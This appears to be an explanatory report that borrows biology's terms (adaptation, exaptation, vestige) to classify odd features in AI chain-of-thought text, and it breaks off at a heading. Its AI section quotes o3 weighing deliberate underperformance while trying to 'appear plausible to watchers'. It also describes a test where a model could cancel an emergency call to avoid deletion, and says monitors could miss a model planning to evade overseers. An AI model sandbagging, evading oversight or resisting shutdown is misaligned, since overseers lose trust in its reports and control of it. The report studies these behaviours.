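# Accident, Leftover or Function? Classifying the Odd Features of AI Reasoning Text

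## Reasoning models and the oddities in their written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. Most of a CoT reads like a person talking through a problem, trying something, checking it and going back. But a model may also repeat one word a dozen times, switch to Chinese halfway through an English derivation, or use a common word in a sense that isn't in any dictionary. In this report, a quirk is a feature like these that recurs in a model's CoT and has no obvious role in solving the task.

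Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes punctuation marks or fragments of rarer words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next, later steps can use the intermediate results it has written down. This is the usual explanation of why written reasoning helps.

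In 2022, researchers found that prompting a model with worked examples, or just asking it to "think step by step", improved its answers to simple logic and maths problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out the steps without being asked because their developers trained them to.

A CoT is ordinary text. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model outputs a special token that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its working there, then outputs another token that opens the "final" channel for the answer. A small program separates the two channels into different streams. With most commercial models, the user sees at most a summary of the analysis stream.

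Because of that secrecy, much of the strange text in public circulation comes from downloadable models or from testers to whom a company gave special access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, see raw CoTs from two of its models for a joint study, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. People tend to quote the passages that struck them, so a quotation is evidence that a quirk exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

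### The training stages

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, from an essay to rough algebra notes. Whatever a CoT later looks like, its wording starts from habits the model learned in pretraining.

Many developers then add midtraining, which is more next-token prediction on a narrower selection of text that often includes reasoning from earlier models. This stage can set the style of a CoT before any training with rewards. The new model can also pick up quirks from earlier models by imitating their reasoning.

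The next stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes its outputs more or less likely according to a reward on the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually bare version, which applied RL directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples, to produce R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program scored each response by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning between the correct tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its CoTs grew steadily longer.

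Safety training usually comes towards the end. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, for instance, or to stop deceiving its users, and it can act on the CoT directly. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness, but only the final summary for helpfulness. In its joint study with Apollo, OpenAI trained versions of its models to read written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. For one model, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, and the trained models began citing the rules in their CoTs.

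Real pipelines are messier than this sequence. R1 first learned to imitate a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then went through RL, then imitated another set of selected examples, then went through RL again with the safety and helpfulness rewards mixed in. A habit in the finished model's CoT could have entered at any of those stages.

The wording of a model's reasoning can drift most during the RL stage. Suppose a model writes two responses to a problem, one in tidy sentences and the other in fragments that keep repeating a word. If both end in the right number, both get the same accuracy reward. DeepSeek deliberately trained R1-Zero this way, hypothesising that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

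Some constraints on the wording remain. A CoT has to lead to the answer, so wording that derails later steps lowers the reward. The model also starts RL with its habits from pretraining, and DeepSeek's method included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow a drift in wording but did not keep the model close to its starting point.

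### What the quirks look like

The most notorious examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage from an o3 test transcript that reads "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another transcript, the model loops through "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" until it writes "Ok I'm going insane", then "Let's step back", and returns to the question it was asked. In o3's reasoning about science puzzles, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in normal human text.

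Other words still appear in sensible sentences but gradually move away from their ordinary meanings, which is called semantic drift. In one transcript, o3 considers doing a task badly on purpose and adds that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers". 1a3orn takes the watchers to be humans who might look at the model's CoT. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that "watchers", like "scoreboard" and "aggregator", stands more broadly for whatever might be grading or overseeing the model from outside its current scenario. They needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, because a sentence about a scoreboard looks normal.

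The word "illusions" appears in both sorts of passage. METR quotes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, deciding whether to reuse some stored programs: "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". (Crates are software packages in the Rust programming language.) "Illusions" is an odd choice, but it appears where a word for a code defect would go, and METR reads the passage as a worry about invalid solutions. In the o3 loop, it is hard to assign the word any meaning.

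Clipped shorthand is a milder oddity. In a fictional test scenario, an executive named Kyle who is about to delete the model is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model can cancel the emergency call. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's chain of thought includes the line "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". A reader who knows the scenario can work out that this means "if Kyle cannot act, perhaps the deletion will not go ahead", but without that context the line is nearly impossible to understand. The model did not cancel the emergency call in any of ten runs.

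Many models mix languages in their reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shows a model working out how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model finds the least common multiple, 60, in English. It then switches to Chinese to list the multiples of 60 and note that the next one, 120, is more than 100. Finally, it returns to English to conclude that the answer is 1. The Chinese is correct and contains a real step of the argument. Across the models studied, mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and the final answer mostly stayed in the language of the question.

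METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 printed CoTs with long rows of dots. A reader commenting on 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every block held exactly 16. The reader also pointed out that METR had trimmed some dots and spaces for brevity, so any counting could have been in the removed part.

The word "wait" hardly looks strange, since people mutter it too. Partway through an algebra problem, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of its derivation. DeepSeek-AI reports that use of the word rose suddenly during training and treats the rise as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work. That may be right, but it leaves open whether the word itself has any effect or merely tends to come just before the rechecking, which does have one.

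The last quirk is that some reasoning steps have little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined the steps that downloadable models wrote for benchmark maths questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and cutting out half of them barely hurt performance. Unlike "illusions illusions", such a step can be a grammatical and correct line of mathematics, so finding it takes an experiment rather than just reading.

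### Why is it there, and what does it do now?

Two questions apply to every feature on this list: why is it there, and what does it do now? Answering the first means identifying a stage of training and what introduced the feature or kept it in place. For the second, the test is whether the finished model's answers or behaviour would change if the feature were gone.

Language mixing shows that knowing where a feature came from doesn't settle whether it has a function. DeepSeek-AI attributes the mixing in R1-Zero to its base model, which was trained on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. This explanation doesn't require the mixing to serve a purpose. But when the company trained R1 with an added reward for language consistency, equal to the share of CoT words in the target language, performance dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer readable text.

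So language mixing, which began as an accident of the training data, may have been helping the model by the time DeepSeek discouraged it. The drop in performance doesn't prove this, because any extra reward can pull training slightly away from accuracy. Wang and colleagues also cite another study, on logic puzzles, in which responses without mixing were more accurate. Even if we knew for certain where the mixing came from, we still wouldn't know whether it helps.

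A phrase could also start out useful and later lose its function. Training might reinforce it early on because it triggers a useful check, and it might persist after the model learns to make the check without it. Biologists face the same problem with bones and feathers, and they have separate names for the possible combinations of origin and use.

Discussions of strange CoTs often confuse where a feature came from with what it does. 1a3orn lists six possible causes: a more efficient private language, accidental by-products of rewarded reasoning, filler that helps a model get unstuck, deliberate concealment from human readers, random drift, and learned habits that clash when a problem triggers several at once. Random drift describes a word's origin, whereas helping a model get unstuck is a function, and the same word could have both. The essay describes how a strange token could begin as an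 accident, be reinforced because it clears the model's recent context, and become a working part of the reasoning. If that happens, the right description of the token depends on the stage of training at which it is examined.

The distinction matters in practice because the usual way to monitor an AI agent is to have another model review its actions and reasoning text, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains. A monitor that mistakes meaningless repetition for a sign of intent raises a false alarm, and one that dismisses "watchers" as more noise can miss a model working out how to get past its overseers.

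## Adaptation, by-product, exaptation and vestige

Evolutionary biologists also ask how a feature arose and what it does now, and for a long time they used the word "adaptation" to answer either question. George Williams reserved the word for features that natural selection had built for their current role. Walter Bock applied it to any feature that helps its owner survive and reproduce, whatever its history. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, compared the two definitions and argued that biologists repeatedly confused them by assuming that a feature's current use was the reason it evolved.

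Charles Darwin had already noticed a case where the two definitions conflict. In a passage that Gould and Vrba quote, he accepts that sutures, the seams between the unfused bones of a young mammal's skull, help the head through the birth canal and may be indispensable for birth. But he points out that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have sutures too. He concludes that sutures come from the way skulls grow and that mammals took advantage of them later. The sutures are therefore an adaptation for birth by Bock's definition but not by Williams's.

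### Adaptations and by-products

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists variation, inheritance and selection as the three ingredients natural selection needs. Where most of the food is nuts, finches whose beaks happen to crack nuts well survive more often than other finches, and their offspring inherit the beak. After enough generations, nearly every finch has such a beak, which is then an adaptation for cracking nuts.

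In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, Williams reserved the word "adaptation" for features whose design a biologist can credit to a long period of selection for one particular role. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, recalls the example Williams used to explain why. A fox that keeps running along its own tracks flattens the snow, which makes each trip easier. The fox benefits, but any foot bearing a fox's weight would flatten snow, so the benefit gives us no reason to think that selection shaped the paw to flatten snow.

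Flattened snow is a by-product, and bodies have many too. Bones are white because they contain a lot of calcium. Buss and colleagues note that selection presumably favoured calcium for its strength, and that the colour came with it.

Biologists often call by-products "spandrels", after an example in Gould and Lewontin (1979), *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, which leave a tapering triangular space wherever two of them meet at right angles. Mounting a dome on four arches always creates four of these spaces, whether or not anyone decorates them. At St Mark's, mosaicists put an evangelist in the upper part of each space and, below him, a man pouring water from a pitcher. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

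Their biological cases work the same way. At least three times, in mites, flies and beetles, females have evolved to reproduce while still larvae. Breeding early helps animals that feed on fungus, which is plentiful but soon gone. Gould and Lewontin think selection for fast breeding already accounts for the mother's larval shape, so it would be foolish to look for some advantage in the shape itself.

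Some features spread by chance. In a small population, one version of a gene can become universal just because the animals carrying it happened to leave more young. Biologists call this genetic drift. Gould and Lewontin list it separately from by-products, since a by-product is caused by something else about the animal. Buss and colleagues call such random features "noise".

### Exaptation and secondary adaptation

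Gould and Vrba coined "exaptation" for features, such as skull sutures, that are useful now but that natural selection did not shape for their current use. They call the adoption of an existing feature for a new use "co-option".

Sometimes the feature already had another function, as bone may have. Gould and Vrba discuss a hypothesis that the earliest vertebrates laid down calcium phosphate in their skin to store phosphate, which active animals need. Much later, bone replaced cartilage in the internal skeleton and held up the body. If the hypothesis is right, the chemistry of making bone is an adaptation for storage that later became an exaptation for support.

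In other cases the feature originally had no function. A snail's shell grows by coiling around an axis, and in many species the coils leave a hollow down the middle called the umbilicus. Some snails use it as a brooding chamber. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, counts the hollow as a spandrel that these snails have put to use. Gould and Lewontin describe something similar in clams. Many molluscs have a pattern of angled lines on or in their shells, and in most of them it seems to do nothing. Some of the patterned clams live buried, where their colours are hidden. But in one flattened species, *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell, and symbiotic algae grow beneath them.

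Gould and Vrba cared most about exaptations that began with no function, a kind biologists had no word for. Biologists already used "preadaptation" for a feature that moved from one function to another, though the term wrongly suggested that evolution plans ahead.

A co-opted feature is unlikely to suit its new job perfectly, so selection often improves it. Gould and Vrba call these improvements secondary adaptations. Four-legged animals inherited the basic arrangement of their limb bones from ancestors that lived in water, so the arrangement is an exaptation for walking on land. Many later changes to the shape and muscles of the limbs are secondary adaptations for walking.

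In a scenario that Gould and Vrba consider without endorsing, feathers first evolved to keep small dinosaurs warm. Some of these animals then used their feathered arms to catch insects, and selection enlarged the arm feathers for that purpose. The larger feathers made flight possible, and selection then reshaped the skeleton and muscle control for flying. At each stage in this scenario, an adaptation for one use became an exaptation for the next, and new adaptations followed.

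The black heron of Africa has added a further stage. It stands in shallow water with its wings spread forward like an umbrella, and it can see fish in their shade. Its wings don't seem to differ from those of close relatives that never hunt this way, but the posture appears to have a genetic basis. So Gould and Vrba call the wing an exaptation for shading and the posture an adaptation for fishing.

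They also said that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle part of the story. Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers did belong to dinosaurs that could not fly. This rules out flight as the original use of feathers but doesn't establish that the original use was warmth.

### Vestiges

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin (1859) used the term "rudimentary organs" for what biologists now call vestiges. Some whales have teeth as foetuses and none as adults. Some beetles have tiny wings sealed under wing-cases that don't open, while other beetles of the same genus have full-sized wings, so there is little doubt that the tiny ones were once full-sized too. Darwin compared these organs to letters that stay in the spelling of a word after people stop pronouncing them, like the k in "knife", and that help historians trace where the word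 came from.

Darwin thought that disuse over many generations was the main cause of the shrinking. Biologists today would explain it by selection. Once an organ stops mattering, selection no longer removes mutations that damage it, and may favour smaller versions because they take less energy to grow.

An organ can lose one function and keep another. A flower's pistil normally catches pollen at its tip and leads it to the ovules. In some plants of the daisy family, the male florets cannot be fertilised, and their pistils lack the part that catches pollen. But the stalk of the pistil still has its hairs, which brush pollen out of the surrounding anthers. Darwin calls the organ rudimentary for the first purpose and perfectly efficient for the second.

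### Sorting the categories, and where the sorting fails

We can distinguish most of these cases by asking whether selection favoured the feature for the effect it has now, and whether the feature has a useful effect now. The word "useful" is needed because everything has some effect, such as the noise a beating heart makes.

| Category | Did selection favour it for its present effect? | Does it have a useful effect now? | Example |
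|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Yes | Yes | A finch's beak, for cracking nuts |
| Exaptation, from an adaptation | No, for a different effect | Yes | Bone, for support |
| Exaptation, from a by-product | No, for none | Yes | A snail's umbilicus, for brooding |
| Vestige | No, for an effect it has lost | No, or hardly any | Teeth in a foetal whale |
| Unused by-product | No, for none | No | The whiteness of bone |

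"Hardly any" in the vestige row is vague, but Darwin needed a similar qualification. By the 1872 edition of the *Origin* (text at Darwin Online), he describes rudimentary organs as either quite useless or "almost useless", and his example of the second is the ostrich's wing, which serves as a sail. Nobody has said how much use an organ may keep before it stops being a vestige. Darwin's next example, the penguin's wing, is useless for flying but excellent for swimming. He thought it was probably a reduced organ that had been modified for a new function, which would make it both a vestige of a flying wing and a working fin.

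A feature can also change category. The first large arm feathers did so when their owners became able to fly, and again after selection had refined them for flight. But "by-product" describes a feature's origin, so it still applies if the feature later gains a use. Gould (1997) therefore still calls the umbilicus a spandrel when snails use this hollow to brood their eggs, which makes it both a by-product and an exaptation.

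It can be unclear what counts as one feature. Gould and Lewontin use the example of the human chin, which looks like a feature with its own history but forms where two regions of the growing jaw meet. A biologist who asks what the chin is for may be asking about something that selection never acted on separately. The heron shows the reverse problem, since the wing and the way the bird holds it are two features with different explanations.

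So a verdict is clear only if it names a feature, an effect and a period. "The feather is an exaptation" leaves out the effect and the period. Evidence could support or refute a fuller version, such as "When dinosaurs first glided, their arm feathers were an exaptation for flight."

### The appendix as a hard case

The human appendix is the standard example of a vestige. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, say that it housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls, and that we no longer need this function. They call it an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. By "adaptation" they mean any feature that exists because selection once favoured it, so for them a vestige is a kind of adaptation. The table uses the term more narrowly and requires the effect to be current.

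More recent studies suggest that the appendix still has a use. Smith, Parker and colleagues collected data on 533 mammal species for *Morphological evolution of the mammalian cecum and cecal appendix* (2017). According to EvMed Review, they found that the appendix had evolved at least 29 times and disappeared at most 12 times. A useless organ would be unlikely to keep appearing, but the pattern doesn't identify the use. When an earlier study drew conclusions from a similar survey, the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb doubted, in *Evolution of the appendix?* (2009), that anatomy alone could settle the matter.

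One proposal is that the appendix shelters gut bacteria, which can repopulate the bowel after an infection flushes it out. Collard, Bardin and colleagues (2023), in *Correlation between the presence of a cecal appendix and reduced diarrhea severity*, examined 20 years of veterinary records for 1,251 primates at a French zoological park. Species with an appendix had less severe diarrhoea, especially early in life. However, the species with an appendix were all lemurs or apes and those without one were all monkeys, so some other difference between these groups could be responsible.

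The evidence from people has a similar weakness. *Childhood appendectomy is linked with higher digestive, respiratory, and genitourinary disease risk* (Byars, Stearns and Boomsma, 2026) used records of about 1.1 million people born in Denmark. Those who had their appendix removed before the age of 12 later had higher rates of 23 of the 25 groups of diseases studied. Digestive disease overall was 47% more common, although inflammatory bowel disease was 42% less common. The study adjusted for family income, birth weight and many other factors, but the operations were not randomly assigned. Because nearly every kind of disease was more common, including influenza, it is hard to rule out some remaining difference between the children who had the operation and those who did not.

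Suppose, though, that the appendix does protect against infection. If selection favoured it for that from the beginning, it is an ordinary adaptation, and textbooks were wrong to call it a vestige. If it began as a chamber for digesting cellulose, it is a vestige of that function, and it was an exaptation for resisting infection when that use began. If clean water and antibiotics have since removed most of the benefit, it may now be becoming a vestige of its second function too.

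### Two meanings of "function"

The claim that the appendix has no function is also ambiguous, because philosophers of biology have two main accounts of function.

According to the selected-effect account, a feature's function is the effect that explains why the feature is there. Larry Wright gave the idea its general form in 1973. *Function and Teleology*, a survey of the debate, illustrates it with windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water. For living things, Ruth Millikan and others explain a feature's presence by natural selection. Hearts both pump blood and make a throbbing sound, but only pumping is their function, because it is the effect that led ancestral hearts to be selected.

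Under this account, a feature can have a function that it cannot perform. Sterelny and Griffiths observe that a polar bear in a concrete enclosure is white for camouflage, even though it is easy to see there. A common objection is that William Harvey knew in the seventeenth century that the heart's function was to pump blood, though he thought God had made it. Millikan replies that the account is a scientific theory of what functions are, not a description of what people mean by the word. People also talked about heat long before they learned that it was the motion of molecules.

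Vestiges cause more trouble. Whales first had teeth because of selection in the distant past, so if all past selection counts towards function, a foetal whale's teeth are still for biting. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version avoids this by counting only recent selection. A feature's function is then the effect that explains why selection has kept it recently, so the foetal teeth no longer have a function.

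Robert Cummins's 1975 causal-role account leaves out history and defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. An anatomist can explain how each part of the knee helps it bend without knowing how knees evolved. The redness of blood has a causal role in blushing, even though any reproductive advantage from blushing does not explain why our blood is red. The account is very permissive, because a doctor can analyse the body's capacity to fail in the same way and so assign parts functions in a disease.

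Sterelny and Griffiths give an example that shows how the two accounts differ. A bacterium picks up a piece of DNA that lets it make a protein no organism has made before, and the protein protects it from an antibiotic. The protein immediately has a causal role in keeping the bacterium alive, but it has no selected function until bacteria that make it have outbred the others.

The four categories draw on both accounts of function. An adaptation has a selected function, and showing that a feature is useful doesn't establish that it has one. A by-product had no selected function when it arose, but it may or may not have a causal role now. An exaptation has a causal role now, but it was originally selected for something else or not selected for anything. A vestige once had a selected function and has lost all or most of the causal role that went with it. Biologists can test a feature's present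 causal role by experiment, but claims about its history are harder to test, and the evidence for them is sometimes missing.

### Is exaptation a trivial category?

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if you trace any adaptation back far enough, you find an ancestor in which the same structure did something else or nothing. The small bones of the mammalian ear, for instance, used to be jaw bones. By that standard, every adaptation is an exaptation, so the new word doesn't separate one kind of adaptation from another.

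*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, reaches a similar conclusion from the penguin's wing. The earliest known penguins were already flightless swimmers, but their bodies were less modified for swimming than those of later penguins. A biologist can describe this change as selection gradually modifying an existing structure, as adaptation normally does.

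Sterelny and Griffiths object that Gould and Vrba give special status to the first of many selection pressures. They argue that flight matters as much as warmth in explaining why there are so many feathers in the world. They would call a feature an adaptation for every purpose that helps explain why it still exists. Buss and colleagues also allow selection to explain either an adaptation's origin or its maintenance. On Godfrey-Smith's account, flight became a function of feathers once selection was keeping them for flight.

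Gould and Vrba anticipated part of this. They say they would not have written the paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else. They were mainly concerned with features that began as by-products, and the history of the penguin's wing is not relevant to those.

This doesn't fully answer Dennett, whose argument also covers structures that once did nothing. A better answer is that features with long histories can relate to their present uses in quite different ways. Selection for easier births may have adjusted when the skull's sutures close, but it did not create the sutures. A biologist who called them an adaptation for birth would still be wrong about why they exist, even though all structures have ancestors.

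Still, the critics are right about features that selection has thoroughly reworked. Calling a modern bird's flight feathers an exaptation adds little beyond the fact that feathers once did something else. The word is most informative when selection has not yet acted on the new use. Sterelny and Griffiths give the good example of reading. Literate people do better in most modern societies, but reading almost certainly depends on older mental capacities, which have not changed in the few thousand years since writing began to spread.

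## How biologists decide between the categories

Giraffes eat leaves that shorter animals can't reach, and the usual explanation for their long necks is that selection favored those that could reach higher. But male giraffes also fight with their necks. Perhaps males with longer necks won more fights and fathered more young, and females have long necks only because both sexes grow in much the same way. Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015), in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)*, use this example to explain why the neck alone can't show which explanation is right. Each explanation assumes a kind of selection on ancestors nobody observed, and the only evidence for that selection is the long neck it supposedly explains.

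Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, such as the one about how the elephant got its trunk. Gould used the phrase in several essays, but his paper with Lewontin on spandrels, which people often credit with the insult, never mentions Kipling.

### Six standards of evidence

*Adaptationism* (Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews, 2002) assesses six standards that researchers use to identify adaptations: comparative, fitness maximisation, beneficial effects, optimal design, tight fit and special design.

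Under the comparative standard, a biologist looks for the same feature in separate lineages that face the same problem. Fish, squid, whales and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles, all have streamlined bodies. Whales descend from land mammals, so they didn't inherit the shape from fish, and the demands of swimming are the obvious explanation for the resemblance. The method covers many species and very long periods, but it doesn't measure selection directly. Olson and Arroyo-Santos point out that some body shapes may be missing from nature because no embryo can grow into them, and a biologist who looks only at existing shapes could wrongly conclude that selection eliminated the rest.

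Researchers who apply the fitness-maximisation standard test whether a feature increases fitness, meaning whether individuals with it leave more offspring than those without it. Olson and Arroyo-Santos describe a thorough study of this kind on jewelweed, whose flowers have a hollow spur containing nectar. Plants with curved spurs tended to have offspring with curved spurs. Hummingbirds stayed longer at flowers with more curved spurs and carried away more pollen. Selection could therefore favour curved spurs in those populations today, but these findings are weak evidence about the selection that first produced them.

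The standard can also miss real adaptations. Buss and colleagues give the example of our taste for fatty food. It probably helped our ancestors get enough calories, but it may now do more harm than good in rich countries. Someone who counted only the children of present-day people could conclude that the taste was never an adaptation.

The beneficial-effects standard is looser, since a feature meets it by doing anything useful for its owner. Meeting it shows that the feature is neither an unused by-product nor a completely useless vestige. But the standard can't separate adaptations from exaptations or from lucky side effects, such as Williams's fox flattening the snow as it walks.

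To apply the optimal-design standard, a researcher lists the competing demands on a feature, calculates the best compromise, and compares it with the actual feature. Blood vessels and plant veins, for example, need a large surface for exchanging materials and short distances for carrying them. For a given amount of tissue, a flat sheet has the most surface and a sphere has the shortest distances, so no shape is best at both. According to an influential model from 1997, the best compromise is a network that branches at smaller and smaller scales, like those in lungs, kidneys and trees. Measurements in plants match the model's predictions in some detail, which is probably not a coincidence.

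However, the researcher chooses which demands go into the model, and there is no agreed rule for how close a match has to be. A poor match also doesn't rule out adaptation. Buss and colleagues list several reasons why selection falls short of the best design. Hedgehogs roll into a ball when threatened, even by cars, because selection hasn't had time to respond to cars. Women's hips are a compromise between running and giving birth. Selection also can't reach a better design if the steps towards it would leave animals worse off.

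Tight fit is a less mathematical version of the same idea, in which the researcher asks how closely the details of a feature match the details of a problem. However, the feature may have come first, and something else may have been shaped to fit it. Noses hold up glasses well because opticians shape glasses to sit on noses, and the mosaics in St Mark's fit the spandrels because artists designed them for those spaces.

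Andrews and colleagues put the most weight on special design, a standard that goes back to Williams. Its signs are complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. An eye, for example, has a lens and a retina that grow from different tissues in the embryo yet line up to form an image. Buss and colleagues explain that the argument is about probability, because the more details a biologist finds that help to solve one problem, the less likely it is that they came together by chance or as a side effect of something else.

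Biologists usually can't calculate this probability, so their judgements differ. Some proposed signs of special design are also weaker than others. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, accept a feature's universal presence in a species as one possible sign, but by-products such as the whiteness of bone can be universal too. Even excellent design for a task doesn't show whether the feature first evolved for that task. A bird's wing, for example, is well designed for flying but evolved from a leg.

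### The burden of proof

Andrews and colleagues criticize Gould, Lewontin and their allies for suggesting alternatives to adaptation too quickly. They argue that before calling a feature an exaptation, a by-product or the result of a constraint (a limit on what selection can produce), a researcher must show that no adaptationist hypothesis explains it better. This means proposing such hypotheses, testing them and systematically rejecting them.

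Buss and colleagues use the female orgasm as an example. One hypothesis is that it evolved to help transport sperm, but the evidence for this was weak when they wrote. Researchers could look for flaws in the tests or propose a different function, such as helping a woman judge a partner. They could also propose that the female orgasm is a by-product of a developmental plan that women share with men, in whom orgasm has an obvious reproductive function.

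Biologists can't establish that a trait is a by-product by rejecting every possible function, because someone can always think of another. Buss and colleagues suggest that biologists should instead name the adaptation that produced the by-product and explain why the two go together. The navel meets this requirement because it is the scar left by the umbilical cord, an adaptation that fed the fetus.

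Buss and colleagues set a similar requirement for exaptations. Gould had suggested that religion, reading, art and war were all by-products of the large human brain, and he sometimes called such things exaptations. They reply that anyone who calls religion an exaptation should say which earlier features it came from, what process put them to a new use, and how the new use helps people survive or reproduce. Without these details, they say, the claim is itself a just-so story.

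The journal that published Andrews and colleagues' article invited commentaries on it. In one of them, *Lack of evidentiary criteria for exaptations?* (2002), Dannemiller denies that Gould and his colleagues had failed to give criteria for accepting their alternatives. He also thinks the complaint that they saw exaptations and by-products everywhere reflects a bias towards the classical Darwinian theory that Gould was trying to expand. *Towards an evolutionary pluralism?* (2002) accuses the other side of haste, arguing that researchers on human behaviour tend to treat adaptationist hypotheses as facts before the relevant disciplines agree on the evidence.

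Dickins and Dickins (2002), in *Is empirical imagination a constraint on adaptationist theory construction?*, restate the proposal in terms of hypothesis testing. Adaptation is the hypothesis being tested, and exaptation, by-product and constraint make up the null hypothesis, which an experimenter keeps unless the evidence goes against it. On this reading, the burden of proof is on whoever claims an adaptation after all. But a researcher who fails to establish an adaptation still doesn't know which of the three alternatives is right, and may have tested the wrong function.

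Dickins and Dickins also doubt that special design can rule out exaptation. They discuss an ability that most researchers in the field think only humans have. If you teach people to choose B when they see A, and C when they see B, they will choose A when they see C without further training. This ability might underlie our use of symbols. If so, the mechanism behind it could still be doing what it did before language existed, while newer mechanisms for grammar or arithmetic use its output. Experiments on infants who haven't yet learned words might help, but they are difficult to run.

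*The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven* (Schaller, 2002) compares demonstrating special design to getting to heaven. Schaller, an atheist, doesn't expect anyone to get to heaven but is glad if trying makes them better people. Similarly, some critics will never accept special design, but trying to demonstrate it can lead researchers to new predictions. For example, everyone already knew that older men tend to prefer younger women, but the same evolutionary reasoning also predicts that teenage boys will prefer women older than themselves, and they do.

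A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a story fitted to known facts, although another theory might have made the same prediction. Andrews and colleagues answered 31 commentators in *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* (2002), defending some of their own claims and modifying others.

Olson and Arroyo-Santos think that no explanation of this kind can avoid circularity completely, because nobody can measure selection in the ancestral population. We infer past selection because it would explain the evidence well. A good explanation differs from a just-so story in the amount and variety of its evidence. A comparison across species, a study of living populations and a model of the best design depend on different assumptions, so an error in one is less likely to mislead someone who has all three.

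### Comparison, history and removal

Most of this evidence comes from comparing species, tracing a feature's history, or removing the feature to see what happens.

Biologists who compare species need a phylogeny, or family tree, to count the separate occasions on which a feature changed. Suppose that forty species of cave fish are blind and forty species of river fish can see. If all forty cave species descend from one blind ancestor, the eyes disappeared only once, and the forty species provide only one piece of evidence that darkness leads to blindness. Any other feature they inherited from that ancestor, such as long fins, would be just as strongly associated with caves. For the same reason, the French zoo's long records on the appendix provided only a handful of independent comparisons.

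Cave animals do much better by this count. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, estimate that hundreds and probably thousands of lineages have lost or reduced their eyes and pigment, including flatworms, molluscs, salamanders and fish. Darkness clearly has something to do with these losses, but their repetition doesn't show how it causes them. They also describe a study of a freshwater crustacean that compared a cave population with a surface population in both Slovenia and Romania. Of 62 bodily features, 18 had changed in the same way in both caves. The losses among these could have come from either selection or the build-up of harmless mutations in organs that no longer had a use.

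Biologists use historical evidence to work out whether a feature appeared before its present use. If it did, as feathers did before flight, the use can't explain why the feature first appeared. If the feature and the use seem to have appeared at about the same time, the evidence is less helpful, because the fossil record has gaps and the use might have come slightly later. Biologists also study how a feature grows in an embryo, which can show that it forms as a consequence of something else, as the human chin does. But an embryo's growth doesn't simply replay the evolution of its species.

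Removal, also called ablation, shows what a feature contributes now. If you kept a fox in its den for a week, snow would cover its tracks, and you could measure how much the packed path had been helping, but you wouldn't learn whether selection had shaped the fox's paws to pack snow. Removal can also understate a feature's importance if something else takes over its work. Surgeons can remove one healthy kidney without causing much harm because the other compensates. The operation itself may also do damage, so a careful experimenter needs a comparison group of animals that had a similar operation but kept the organ.

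### How the Mexican cavefish lost its eyes

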